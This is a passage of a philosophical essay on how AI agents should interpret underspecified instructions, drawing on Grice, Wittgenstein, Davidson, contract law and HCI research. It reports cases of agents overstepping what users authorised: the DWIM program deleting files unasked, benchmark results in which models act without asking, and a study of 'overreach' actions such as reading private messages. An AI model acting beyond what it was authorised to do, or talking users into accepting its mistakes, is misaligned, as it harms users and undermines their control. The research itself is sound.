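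In *Radical and Moderate Pragmatics*, Cappelen and Lepore call Searle and Travis radicals for holding that words underdetermine truth conditions in every sentence, or nearly every one. They call Sperber, Wilson and Carston, and Recanati in his earlier work, moderates for holding that this happens only in some sentences. Recanati's 2002 paper is closer to the radicals. In it he suggests that when we learn a word, we learn a collection of situations to which people have applied it, and that we then apply it to a new situation if that situation is similar enough in the ways that matter at the time.

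Similarity depends on what we are comparing. Recanati cites the psychologist Amos Tversky, who asked people whether Austria is more like Sweden or Hungary. When Poland was also on the list, people chose Sweden, but when Norway replaced Poland, they chose Hungary. The meaning of "clean up" may shift in a similar way. People clean up kitchens by putting most things back where they belong, and clean up disks by deleting things. Whether the folder is more like a kitchen or a disk will depend on why the user cares about it.

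### Water in the refrigerator

Around 1970, the computer scientist Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that obeyed typed orders about a simulated table of blocks. That world contained little except blocks, pyramids and a box, so Winograd could settle most of the background in advance, but the program still had to guess what users meant. In a dialogue that *SHRDLU the Robot* reproduces, someone asks "What colour is it?" just after the program has mentioned a green pyramid. The program states which other object it takes "it" to mean, then answers "red".

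Winograd and Flores (1986), in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, describe a conversation in which one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first person can't see any and asks where it is. The second answers that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

Whether "yes" was a true answer is disputed. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's used nearly the same example, with celery, and called "yes" technically correct. A follower of Grice could agree but add that the answer is misleading, because it implies there is water to drink. A contextualist would say the question was about drinkable water, so the right answer was "no".

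A similar example from Travis helps separate these two accounts. The only milk in a refrigerator is a puddle at the bottom. Hugo is looking dejectedly at his black coffee, and Odile tells him, "There's milk in the refrigerator." Travis thinks this is false. But he thinks the same words are true if Hugo has just sat down in his armchair after cleaning the refrigerator, and Odile looks inside and says them sternly. If the first remark were true but misleading, people should call both remarks true. Hansen and Chemla's participants sided with Travis, which gives the contextualist some support.

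According to *On understanding computers and cognition*, a set of notes on their 1987 reply to reviewers, Winograd and Flores held that language evokes an understanding that depends on the listener's own background of concerns and practices, rather than conveying information. They thought the example showed something about computers too, and they wanted designers to treat computers as tools for human commitment and action and stop treating them as representations of knowledge.

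John McCarthy (1986), one of the founders of AI research, drew a milder conclusion from the book. He especially liked the refrigerator question. He conceded that some of the book's examples caused trouble for existing methods, but thought researchers could handle them by extending those methods. They would need non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, and perhaps a formal theory of contexts.

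Language models picked up much of this background from text, without anyone writing it down as rules. A current model hardly needs to be told that someone who asks for water probably wants to drink it. So the exchange is no longer good evidence of what computers can't do. But it still suggests that answering correctly takes knowledge the question doesn't contain, and a model that answers well does so because it has that knowledge.

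### Choosing the sense of a word

As Grice's sentence about the vice showed, a recipient needs some context to identify even the most minimal literal content. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) discuss the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window", which can be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They ask what determines which of these a speaker has literally said.

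In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat or something similar. Her listeners naturally take her to mean the sports equipment, which would make her statement true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge it false. If so, the sense of "bat" followed her intention, even though all the evidence available to her listeners pointed to the sports equipment. They give no data on what people would say, but the judgement seems plausible.

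Suppose a wildlife photographer tells an agent, "Delete the bat files." The folder contains photographs of bats and also some Windows scripts whose names end in ".bat". The agent can't work out the literal content before considering what the photographer meant, because the instruction has two possible literal contents until the agent settles which files the photographer meant. Minimalists accept this. Cappelen and Lepore assume that ambiguities are resolved and references fixed before they ask whether meaning determines truth conditions. So both sides agree that an agent needs some evidence about the speaker from the start, but they disagree about how much it needs after that.

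### What "too literal" means

If contextualists are right, nothing can follow the words of an instruction without interpreting them. Even the genie of folklore, who grants a wish word for word and ruins the person who made it, would have to interpret the wish, and so would a badly behaved computer imagined as doing the same.

An agent that deletes everything in a folder when a user types "Clean up this folder" has interpreted the instruction. It has assumed that the user wants the contents gone but the folder itself kept, that the job should be done now and only once, and that the copies on the backup drive should stay. The instruction states none of this. People might well call the agent too literal, but that term describes a bad interpretation, in this case the assumption that the user wanted an empty folder.

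The phrase is still useful because it describes a recognisable mistake. An agent that emails the whole company when a user types "Email everyone about the meeting" has relied on assumptions that would suit many uses of those words and ignored what was special about this one. That differs from misreading "everyone" as the name of a mailing list. But an agent told to take us literally can't stop interpreting. At most, it can rely less on guesses about this particular user and ask more questions.

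### How minimalists reply

Cappelen and Lepore think these examples prove much less than they seem to. They discuss another of Travis's examples, "Smith weighs 80kg". Smith has been dieting, and his scale reads 80kg when he weighs himself naked before breakfast. A friend who repeats the figure at work that day seems to speak truly, even though Smith has since put on a heavy overcoat and eaten an enormous lunch. But if Smith is about to step into a lift that can take only 80kg more, the same words at the same moment seem false and could get people killed.

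Travis concludes that "Smith weighs 80kg" has no truth conditions of its own. Cappelen and Lepore answer that it is true if and only if Smith weighs 80kg, and that we judge the sentence true exactly when we judge that he weighs that much. They don't think a theory of meaning has to settle whether he should be weighed clothed. They also point out that such questions never run out. If "Steel isn't strong enough" is incomplete because it doesn't specify for what, then "Steel isn't strong enough to support the roof" is incomplete too, because it doesn't specify for how long. Moderates therefore have no principled way to decide when a sentence is complete, and radicals have to admit that people say true things without answering every such question.

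They also separate the truth of a sentence from the truth of what somebody says with it. In their view, "It's raining" is true if it is raining anywhere, so almost every utterance of it is true, even if the speaker used it to say, falsely, that it was raining in New York. This would let them accept the judgements Hansen and Chemla's participants made about the milk, by treating those as judgements about what Odile said.

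This reply may save literal content as part of a theory of meaning, but it makes that content mostly useless to someone who has to act. On this view, a person obeys "Cut the grass" if and only if they cut the grass. That is true, but it doesn't help the person holding the knife decide what to do. The point about stopping is more helpful. If no instruction answers every question, an agent can't wait for one that does. It needs to answer the questions whose outcome the user would care about. We can call an instruction underspecified when it leaves such questions open. "Clean up this folder" is underspecified, while "Delete the temporary files" often isn't, even though it doesn't specify the order of deletion.

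### Davidson on malapropisms

The American philosopher Donald Davidson went further than most contextualists in doubting that a shared language explains how people understand each other. The title of his 1986 paper *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in an eighteenth-century play, who says it when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Audiences understand her at once, although no rule of English gives her words that meaning.

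Davidson explains this by distinguishing each party's prior theory of the speaker's words from their passing theory. The hearer's prior theory is how they are prepared to interpret the speaker before the conversation starts, and their passing theory is how they actually interpret the words on this occasion. The speaker's passing theory is how they intend the hearer to interpret them. Communication succeeds when the two passing theories agree, whether or not the prior theories did.

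If a user types "Achieve last year's invoices", an agent can't make sense of the instruction using only its prior theory, standard English. It could decide that the user meant "archive" or "retrieve". If the user meant "archive" and the agent archives the invoices, the two have understood each other. Davidson thinks there are no rules for reaching a passing theory that works. He concludes that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is the clearly defined, shared structure that many philosophers and linguists have supposed.

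This still leaves a difference between what words mean and what a speaker hints at. Davidson thinks words have a "first meaning" on each occasion, and Mrs Malaprop could have been hinting at something else by her remark about epithets. But he denies that conventions learned in advance fix that first meaning.

Davidson's critics think he went too far. According to Lepore and Ludwig, the British philosopher Michael Dummett objected that the argument, if it worked, would undercut Davidson's own programme in the philosophy of language. Simpson (2003), in *Interpretation and Skill*, thinks the main weakness is the claim that people can communicate without a shared language. The invoice example suggests why this claim is hard to accept. The agent can work out that "achieve" means "archive" because it understands "last year's invoices" in the ordinary way and already knows the word "archive". A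 user who got every word wrong would probably not be understood at all.

### Instructions that leave less to interpret

Even if every instruction needs interpretation, some need far less than others. Suppose a user types a shell command, a line in a fixed format that the operating system carries out directly, to remove every file in the current folder whose name ends in ".tmp". The programmers who wrote the shell have already decided what counts as a match. The instruction "Delete the empty folders" left open whether a folder containing only a hidden file counts as empty, but the standard Unix command for removing an empty folder settles this, because it fails if there is a hidden file inside. A contextualist can fairly say that these commands still depend on background assumptions, which the programmers built into the software. But the user can look those assumptions up, and they stay the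 same from one day to the next.

Exact figures also leave less room for interpretation. Hansen thinks that the meaning of purely mathematical statements may not vary with the occasion, since nobody can think of a setting where calling the number four even would be false. The meaning of figures about the world can still vary, as the example of Smith and the lift shows. "Keep this folder under 10 gigabytes" is much more definite than "Keep this folder small", but some programs count a gigabyte as a billion bytes and others as about 7% more.

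"Delete nothing" also leaves some cases unclear, such as whether an agent may overwrite an old draft with a new one. But an agent that is unsure whether a step counts as deleting can usually comply by not taking it. An agent told to "clean up this folder" can't comply by doing nothing.

The distinction between literal and interpreted instructions therefore seems to survive as a matter of degree. Carston, a contextualist, writes in a passage Cappelen and Lepore quote that the words contribute anywhere from nearly all of what someone says to very little of it. Cappelen and Lepore would object that nobody can say where one kind of sentence ends and the other begins, but a distinction can hold without a sharp boundary, as the one between short and tall people does.

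One rough way to place an instruction on this scale is to imagine giving it to ten competent recipients who know nothing about the user. With "Delete nothing", they would probably all leave the files alone. With "Clean up this folder", some would sort, some would delete, and the more careful ones would ask. Agreement on the first instruction would depend on shared assumptions as well as the words, so it wouldn't refute Searle. But an agent that deleted a file after being told "Delete nothing" would have much less excuse than one that guessed wrong about "Clean up this folder".

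## The view that what a user meant is settled during the exchange

Minimalists and contextualists disagree about how much the words of an instruction express, but both usually assume that the user had something definite in mind when typing it. The agent's job is then to find out what that was. Wittgenstein and many researchers in human-computer interaction give reasons to doubt that assumption. Users may begin with only part of an intention and work out the rest as they see what the system does, so the complete intention the agent is looking for may not exist yet.

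### Ruling out dice without thinking of them

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that someone asks him to show some children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the person objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the person must have thought of excluding dice when giving the order.

The speaker probably never thought about dice, yet the objection seems fair. Later in the book, Wittgenstein says we can correctly tell someone "I meant you to do this here" even if the case never occurred to us, because meaning something doesn't consist in thinking of it. His main example is a teacher who orders a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, and believes he is going on in the same way. The teacher meant him to write 1002 after 1000, but can't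 have thought of every step in advance, since there are infinitely many.

For Wittgenstein, to say that the teacher meant 1002 all along is roughly to say what the teacher would have answered if asked. He compares it to saying that you would have jumped into the water after somebody if they had fallen in.

This suggests a test. The speaker meant to exclude gambling if they would have said no when asked about it, and most people would say no however the question was worded. But suppose a user tells an agent "Clean up this folder" and the agent asks about old drafts of a report. The user might say "delete them" if the agent calls them superseded drafts, and "keep them" if it calls them earlier versions. If the answer depends on the wording, there was probably no earlier fact about what the user meant, and the user is at least partly deciding when they answer. Grice allowed for such answers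 but thought they occurred only in a few very difficult cases. They may be much more common with AI agents, since users often don't remember what is in the folder.

Wittgenstein doesn't think this makes an order defective. If you tell someone in a city square to "stand roughly there", they can obey you even though you drew no boundary around the spot. He also says that if somebody else drew a sharp boundary around the word "game", he couldn't accept it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he hadn't wanted to draw one. An agent that asks about old drafts is proposing such a boundary for "clean up".

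Wittgenstein (1953) also doubts that the speaker has a fuller sentence in mind. In another example from *Philosophical Investigations*, a builder calls "Slab!" and an assistant brings one. Wittgenstein asks how the builder can mean "Bring me a slab" while saying only one word, and denies that wanting the slab consists in thinking the longer sentence. Similarly, a user who types "photos, backup drive" may never have had a complete instruction in mind for the agent to reconstruct.

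### Do What I Mean

DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", was one of the first programs designed to act on what its user meant. Warren Teitelman wrote it for a version of the programming language Lisp. Teitelman (1972) described the wider idea that users should address the computer through an active intermediary. This "programmer's assistant" would collect information about what users and their programs were doing and use it to help them.

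DWIM itself dealt mostly with slips. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM* explains that the system ran when a command caused an error, such as a misspelt function name, or a 9 typed instead of a left parenthesis because the user had missed the shift key. Users could choose between two modes. In "cautious" mode, DWIM proposed a correction and waited for approval, though it usually went ahead if the user didn't answer within a set time. In "trusting" mode, it made most corrections without asking. It normally behaved as if it were in trusting mode for anything the user typed for immediate execution.

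In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that a later version of DWIM worked surprisingly often. She sees DWIM as a small version of the problem of getting AI to do what people mean. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, reports in its entry *DWIM* that Teitelman had built the program to fix his own typing errors and that it often mishandled other people's. Some of those users claimed the name stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine".

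The same entry describes a programmer at the research centre Xerox PARC, where Teitelman had added DWIM to the program that carried out typed commands. To free disk space, the programmer typed a command to delete every file whose name ended in a dollar sign, which the editor there used to mark backups. There were no such files, so DWIM displayed a message saying it assumed he had meant to delete every file, and started deleting them. He stopped it after it had deleted about half a dozen.

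The manual says that DWIM's mistakes do no harm, since the error would have interrupted the user anyway and they can undo a bad correction. It mentions one exception, a correction that starts destroying information before the user can stop it, and adds that this hadn't happened yet. The PARC story, if the glossary's account is accurate, is very close to that exception.

This story doesn't support the view that meaning is settled during the exchange, because the programmer knew what he wanted and had typed it correctly. DWIM went wrong by treating a command that had nothing to act on as a typing mistake. It was designed for errors that, according to the manual, another Lisp programmer could correct without knowing the purpose of the program. This approach works for a misspelt word with only one plausible correction, but not when the user has typed a correct sentence and hasn't decided what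 it should cover.

### Plans and photocopiers

In his 1986 essay *Cognitive Engineering*, the psychologist Donald Norman described two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution separates what the person wants from the actions the machine offers. In one of his examples, a bather wants to control the water's temperature and flow, but the two taps control the hot and cold supplies. The gulf of evaluation separates the machine's state from what the person can tell about it.

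AI agents narrow the first gulf, since users can describe a result without knowing the commands that produce it. But agents can easily widen the second. If an agent replies "Done, the folder is clean," the user may not know which files it removed.

In Norman's model, a person forms a goal, turns it into an intention, acts, and then compares the result with the goal. He accepted that people don't always go through these stages in order. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox PARC, raised a more basic doubt about the role of intentions in her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*. She filmed people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system for the first time, working in pairs so that they would talk about what they were doing.

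The users began by telling the machine what kind of copying job they had. Its designers had written a plan for each job, and the machine followed the users' progress by matching their actions to the steps of that plan. But it could detect only actions that changed its own state, such as opening a cover or pressing a button. It couldn't detect two people arguing about what an instruction meant. So if their actions happened to fit the plan, they could misunderstand the job completely without the machine detecting a problem. When it displayed the same instruction twice, they had trouble telling whether to repeat the step for the next page or whether they had done it wrong the first time.

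Suchman concluded that plans are resources people use when they act, and don't determine what they do. In her example, someone about to canoe down rapids may well plan a route between the rocks, but once in the water they rely on skill and respond to the current. The plan is still useful because it puts them in a good position to use that skill.

Critics thought Suchman's conclusion was too strong. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in 1993 that programs which represent goals and plans can also respond to changing circumstances. That seems right, and current agents routinely revise their plans. But Suchman's point also applies to the user. Someone who sets out to empty a folder may find a spreadsheet they had forgotten and decide to keep half the files. Even an agent that had understood the original plan perfectly would then be following an outdated one.

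### Building common ground

People talking to each other handle such changes partly by checking as they go. In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan call this process grounding. One person presents something, and the exchange isn't complete until the other has given some evidence of understanding it, by nodding, saying "uh-huh" or making a relevant reply. They need to understand each other only well enough for their current purposes. Clark and Brennan also think people try to limit their combined effort, so a speaker may offer a rough description and let the listener help improve it.

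An earlier experiment by Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs shows how a phrase can get its meaning this way. In each of six rounds, one person described twelve abstract figures so that a partner, who couldn't see them pointing, could put matching cards in the same order. In the first round, speakers used about 41 words per figure, and might describe one as somebody ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the last round they needed about eight, and "the ice skater" was enough. Clark and Michael Schober later found that people who overheard the whole conversation matched the figures less accurately than the partner did.

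The result suggests that someone reading the log of a user's session with an agent may misjudge what the two had come to understand by "the old stuff". It doesn't prove that the meaning was unsettled when the speaker began, because the overhearers couldn't ask questions.

Agents also change who can most easily clarify what the user wants. Writing a precise instruction takes a user some time, while an agent can quickly list the forty files it proposes to delete. By Clark and Brennan's reasoning, users will often type something vague and expect the agent to reply with a list.

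### Users who can't yet say what they want

Hariharan Subramonyam, Roy Pea and colleagues argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2024) that Norman's two gulfs leave out an earlier difficulty, which language models make worse. A user has to turn a goal into an intention clear enough to put into a prompt. This requires some idea of whether the model can do the task, how to instruct it, and how to tell whether the output meets the goal, all of which the user may lack.

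A user might type "Make this report better" and get back a version half as long. The user then realises that they wanted better prose without cuts, which they hadn't considered because they didn't expect any. The second version keeps everything, but now the introduction seems too slow. By the end, the user has a fairly detailed idea of a good report, mostly from rejecting bad ones. An agent that asked twenty questions before starting might have learned less, since the user couldn't have answered many of them.

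Subramonyam and colleagues offer mainly a theory, so we don't know how often users work out what they want during the exchange. It is probably common in writing and design, and rare when someone asks for a file by name. Drafts also work well only because the user can discard them. An agent can't use the same method for actions that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting a photograph.

### When to act, ask or wait

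An agent that is unsure what the user wants can act on its best guess, ask, or do nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. He applied this in LookOut, an experimental program at Microsoft. It read the email a user had just opened, estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, and then either filled in an appointment, asked whether they wanted one, or left them alone.

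If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal in question, each option has an expected utility of this form:

- value if acting: *p* × u(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, no goal)
- value if asking: *p* × u(ask, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(ask, no goal)
- value if waiting: *p* × u(wait, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(wait, no goal)

Here u is how good or bad that outcome would be for the user. On a graph, each option is a straight line, and the lines cross at the thresholds where the agent should switch from one option to another.

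In the folder example, *p* is now the chance that the agent's best guess is right. Suppose a correct clean-up is worth 1, asking a question subtracts 0.2, and the answer removes all doubt. Asking is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If a wrong action is worth −20, perhaps because it destroys the photographs, acting is worth *p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 21*p* − 20. This is more than 0.8 only if *p* is above 20.8/21, so the agent should act without asking only if it is more than about 99% confident. If a wrong action is worth −1, acting is worth 2*p* − 1 and the threshold is 90%.

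More generally, the agent should act without asking only if its chance of being wrong is below the penalty for a question divided by the sum of the value of success and the penalty for a mistake. The same formula gives the 75% confidence threshold in Bila and colleagues' block-building game, and it shows why making actions reversible helps. If the agent moves files to a bin and the penalty for a mistake is only 0.1, it can act when it is about 82% confident.

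Waiting is never the best choice in the folder example because the user has certainly asked for something. LookOut's users often wanted no help, and a question would then only have annoyed them. With the same values and a penalty of 20 for unwanted action, a program like LookOut should wait if *p* is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 99%, and act if it is higher.

Horvitz let these values change with the situation. If a user is concentrating on something else, unwanted help is more annoying, so the program should be more confident before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the program should act more readily. He also recommended doing less when uncertain. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose the day.

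The rule assumes that the user either has the goal or doesn't. If they have never considered the old drafts, there is no answer for the agent to be 90% sure of. We can fix this by letting *p* be the chance that the user would be content with the result if they saw and understood it. That is probably what matters most when deciding what to do. But it is a poor basis for deciding who is responsible, because users can be content with a result they never asked for.

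### How often language models ask

Horvitz later worked with Omar Shaikh, Hussein Mozannar and others on *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), a study of whether language models do this kind of checking. They analysed logs of conversations with assistants, including large collections from real users. The models were about a third as likely as people to ask for clarification, and a sixteenth as likely to follow up with a further request. Early failures to establish common ground also predicted later breakdowns. The models in those logs are now old, so the exact ratios may no longer hold.

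Models can also struggle when users give instructions in stages. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task, partly because models guessed the missing details early and then relied too heavily on their guesses. The models tested are no longer current, but if users often settle what they mean as they go, sticking to the first interpretation is especially damaging.

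More recent evidence comes from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a benchmark of 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. Ten models had to choose between acting, asking permission, asking for a missing fact, and refusing. In one scenario, the user says to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the bin, where it can be recovered for 30 days, is a reasonable way to comply. Permanently deleting it is more doubtful, though the instruction is the same.

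The benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often models chose to act, from the model that changed least to the one that changed most. Visibility is an exception because the changes went in both directions.

| What changed | Change in how often models acted |
|---|---|
| The user no longer asked for the action | −78.3 to −100 |
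| The action became irreversible | −16.7 to −63.3 |
| A mistake became more costly | 0 to −65.0 |
| Other people would see the result | −16.7 to +1.7 |

The figures for irreversibility and cost are rough, because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else. Still, the models were clearly more reluctant to take an action nobody had requested. The three computer science students who labelled the scenarios were less strict, and their votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8% when the user had asked for something narrower. All three agreed on the right response in only 79 of the 156 scenarios, so even careful readers often disagree about what an instruction permits. That doesn't show that a real user would have been undecided, and three students are a very small sample.

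A model's judgment of an action is also a poor guide to what the model does. When Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, every model asked the user less often than it had when judging the same cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 47.5% of the time when judging and 4.2% when acting. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action, so we don't know what caused the drop. The drop matters because agents that asked first exceeded their authority less often in a separate test called AuthorizationBench.

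Questions also don't always remove the doubt, although the worked example assumed they would. Whenever a model asked something during these tasks, the experimenter replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." After a request for permission, the model acted 97.5% of the time. After a question about timing, such as "today or tomorrow?", it acted only a third of the time, which is understandable because the reply didn't specify a time.

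Three of the models scored much higher, at least 97.3%, when they were given written policies that determined the right answer. An obvious remedy is therefore to have users write down in advance what an agent may do.

### Rules that users write in advance

In August 2026, Ting Yan tested this remedy on 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), they supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, were what Yan calls overreach, meaning actions outside what the user authorised, even if they might be helpful.

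One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all those that overreached, to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Approval requests per person |
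|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model, which passed some actions to the participant | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The participant's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The group with rules blocked the least. Its gap with the first group was 20.1 percentage points after adjusting for the particular actions and their order. The smaller gap with the second group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of requests, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

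The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They were therefore asked about most of the overreach as it came up, and they approved two-thirds of what they saw. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and ten chose "never".

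Some of this fits the view that people settle what they want case by case. Before the simulated day, participants said how they wanted an agent to handle two examples from each category. The group with rules gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases, most of which became "ask" rules. In those 66 cases, participants had no single preference about a category such as "spending money" that a rule could record. But in another 52 cases they answered "ask" to both examples, so many of them apparently preferred to be consulted.

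It is less clear that the approvals were mistakes. The actions counted as overreach because they lay outside the assigned task, but someone who approves travel insurance when asked has now authorised it. All 31 participants in this group who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes, which seems sensible. Reading private messages is more worrying, and 17 of 23 agreed to that. The accounts were imaginary, so participants risked nothing by approving, and the results don't show whether they considered each decision or clicked carelessly.

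If users approve some actions carelessly, asking isn't always the cautious choice. In the earlier case where a wrong action is worth −20, if the user's answer leads to the right action only 95% of the time, asking is worth 0.95 − (0.05 × 20) − 0.2 = −0.25. The agent would then do better to leave the folder alone.

### Definite intentions and too many questions

One objection to this view is that many intentions are definite before the exchange begins. A user who types "Delete every file in this folder that ends in .tmp" usually knows what they want, and so did the programmer at PARC. Even when the wording is indirect, a recipient can often work out the intention without asking. "I don't know how to start this assignment," for example, is normally a request for guidance. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) found that people rated a model's responses as more relevant and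 better when prompting made the implied intent explicit. Hota and Jokinen wrote the test messages themselves, so real ones may be harder to interpret, but the results suggest that a user's first message is often enough to work out what they meant.

Letting later events settle what a user meant is also dangerous. Suppose the agent deletes the photographs and points out how much space it has saved, and the user says, "Oh well, I suppose that's what I wanted." If that reply determines what the user meant, an agent could make its mistakes correct by talking users into accepting them.

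People who hold this view can concede a good deal here. Wittgenstein agrees that the teacher meant 1002, and that someone who explains what they meant is partly describing the past. He suggests we can say that such a person both reports a connection and creates one. So an intention can exclude dice, or deleting the photographs, without settling what should happen to the old drafts. The user can decide about the drafts later, but that decision doesn't change what the agent had been told when it acted. Who is to blame for the lost photographs depends on what was settled before the agent deleted them.

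The other, practical objection is that people delegate work so that they can think about something else, and as Pochampally points out, an agent that asks about everything defeats that purpose. With the earlier figures, the burden of asking separately about each of the forty temporary files would total 8, eight times the value of the clean-up. Frequent requests may also wear users down until they approve them without reading.

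That supports asking fewer and better questions. The agent can show one list of forty files and ask once, for a penalty of 0.2. It can move the files to a bin and say where they are, so the user only needs to respond if something is wrong. It can also remember that this user keeps old drafts. Horvitz's rule already counts the user's time against asking, so an agent that followed it wouldn't ask about trivial matters.

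The exchange can't settle what the user meant when the user is asleep or on a plane and the agent has to choose between two interpretations immediately. If the user hasn't already settled the question, the agent needs a default, much as courts do when the parties to a contract never considered the event in dispute.

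## The view that an instruction means what a reasonable recipient would take it to mean

When a speaker had nothing definite in mind, courts usually ask what a sensible, informed person in the recipient's place would have understood. Some philosophers and lawyers think this reasonable-recipient standard is the right test even when the speaker did have something definite in mind. They hold that the words and the circumstances in which the recipient received them together determine what was asked for, and that the speaker's private intention does not.

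The main rival to this view is that what we mean depends on what we intend to convey. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* calls this intentionalism and gives Grice's work as an example. The best-known objection to intentionalism draws on Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Humpty Dumpty claims that a word means whatever he chooses it to mean.

### Humpty Dumpty's "glory"

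In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), Humpty Dumpty finishes an argument with "There's glory for you!" and, when Alice doesn't understand, explains that by "glory" he meant "a nice knock-down argument". When she objects, he says that his words mean whatever he chooses. If the speaker's intention alone determines meaning, it is hard to say where he goes wrong. A user could then type "Archive the photographs", privately mean "delete them", and truthfully complain that the agent had disobeyed by archiving them.

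In the 1960s this scene became part of a dispute about reference. The American philosopher Keith Donnellan had argued that a speaker can use a description to refer to someone it doesn't fit. For example, you might successfully ask about "the man drinking a martini" when his glass holds only water. Alfred MacKay's paper likened Donnellan to Humpty Dumpty. As Woodfield recounts in *On Referring Referentially*, MacKay objected that such a remark may tell the audience who the speaker has in mind, but that this isn't reference.

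Donnellan replied in 1968 that you can't intend a result without some expectation of bringing it about, which is why a sane adult can't flap their arms intending to fly. Humpty Dumpty knew Alice wouldn't understand him, so he couldn't have intended her to. But Donnellan pointed out that he could end his own reply with "There's glory for you" and mean exactly what Humpty Dumpty meant, because his readers knew the story. An Open University course makes the same point by distinguishing intending from choosing or wanting. According to Talmage (1996), in *Davidson and Humpty Dumpty*, Davidson answered similarly. However, in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions* (2020), the philosopher Michael Devitt denies that there is any such limit on what a speaker can intend to communicate.

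Even if Donnellan is right, his answer depends on what the speaker expects, and that expectation can be foolish. A user may feel sure that an agent will take "the old stuff" to mean the 2019 invoices. The user can then intend those invoices, even though no recipient could have worked that out. Someone who thinks the user still didn't ask for the 2019 invoices needs a stricter test, based on what the recipient could reasonably have recognised.

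### The wrong tie

The philosopher Christopher Gauker uses a story about neckties to argue for a test of this kind. Harry is trying on ties when Sally says, "That would go nicely with your new jacket." She is thinking of the tie he tried on two ties ago, but he is now wearing a garish pink-and-green one, so he can only take her to mean that one. Gauker concludes that her words were about the pink-and-green tie. He argues that hearers can't look into speakers' minds, so whatever determines the meaning has to be something hearers could normally be aware of.

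*A Plea for Pragmatics* defends intentionalism by comparing Harry to a detective. Whether the butler did it depends on what happened in the kitchen, which the detective never saw. He works from fingerprints and bloodstains, and he can be reliable without being infallible. Similarly, Sally's intention could determine what she meant, while her words and the scene are only Harry's evidence. On this account, Harry's interpretation was reasonable but wrong.

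Under both accounts, Harry should act the same way, since he could hardly have done better with what he had. Suppose a user looks at a list of files and types "Delete that one" while thinking of a file that has scrolled off the screen. The two accounts differ over whether the agent misunderstood or the user misspoke, but not over what a sensible agent would have done. The reasonable-recipient standard is therefore better supported as a rule for recipients than as a theory of meaning.

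### Contracts and soup meat

Contract law puts the public reading first because people need to rely on what others say to them, and they couldn't if a private reservation might undo any promise. Lawyers call this the objective theory of contract. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Zehmer had signed a note on the back of a restaurant bill, agreeing to sell Lucy his farm for $50,000. He later said that he had been drinking and the deal was a joke. Virginia's highest court enforced the sale because Lucy had reasonably taken him to be serious.

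The German-born American jurist Francis Lieber had applied similar thinking to household orders in the 1830s. A housekeeper gives a servant some money and says, "Fetch some soupmeat." Lieber lists eight things the servant has to understand, including that the money is for the meat and isn't a present, that he should go to the family's usual butcher or somewhere else convenient, that he should pay a fair price and bring back the change, and that the meat is for the household and not for himself. The housekeeper states none of this, so the servant has to infer it through common sense and good faith.

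Lieber adds that listing all eight points wouldn't have prevented every misunderstanding, since each would have needed further explanation. Searle made much the same argument about hamburgers 140 years later. Searle was interested in what determines whether the order has been obeyed, while Lieber wanted to know what the servant ought to do. Lieber also mentions good faith, which matters because a servant who pockets the change on the grounds that nobody told him to return it has probably understood the order perfectly well.

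### Vehicles in the park

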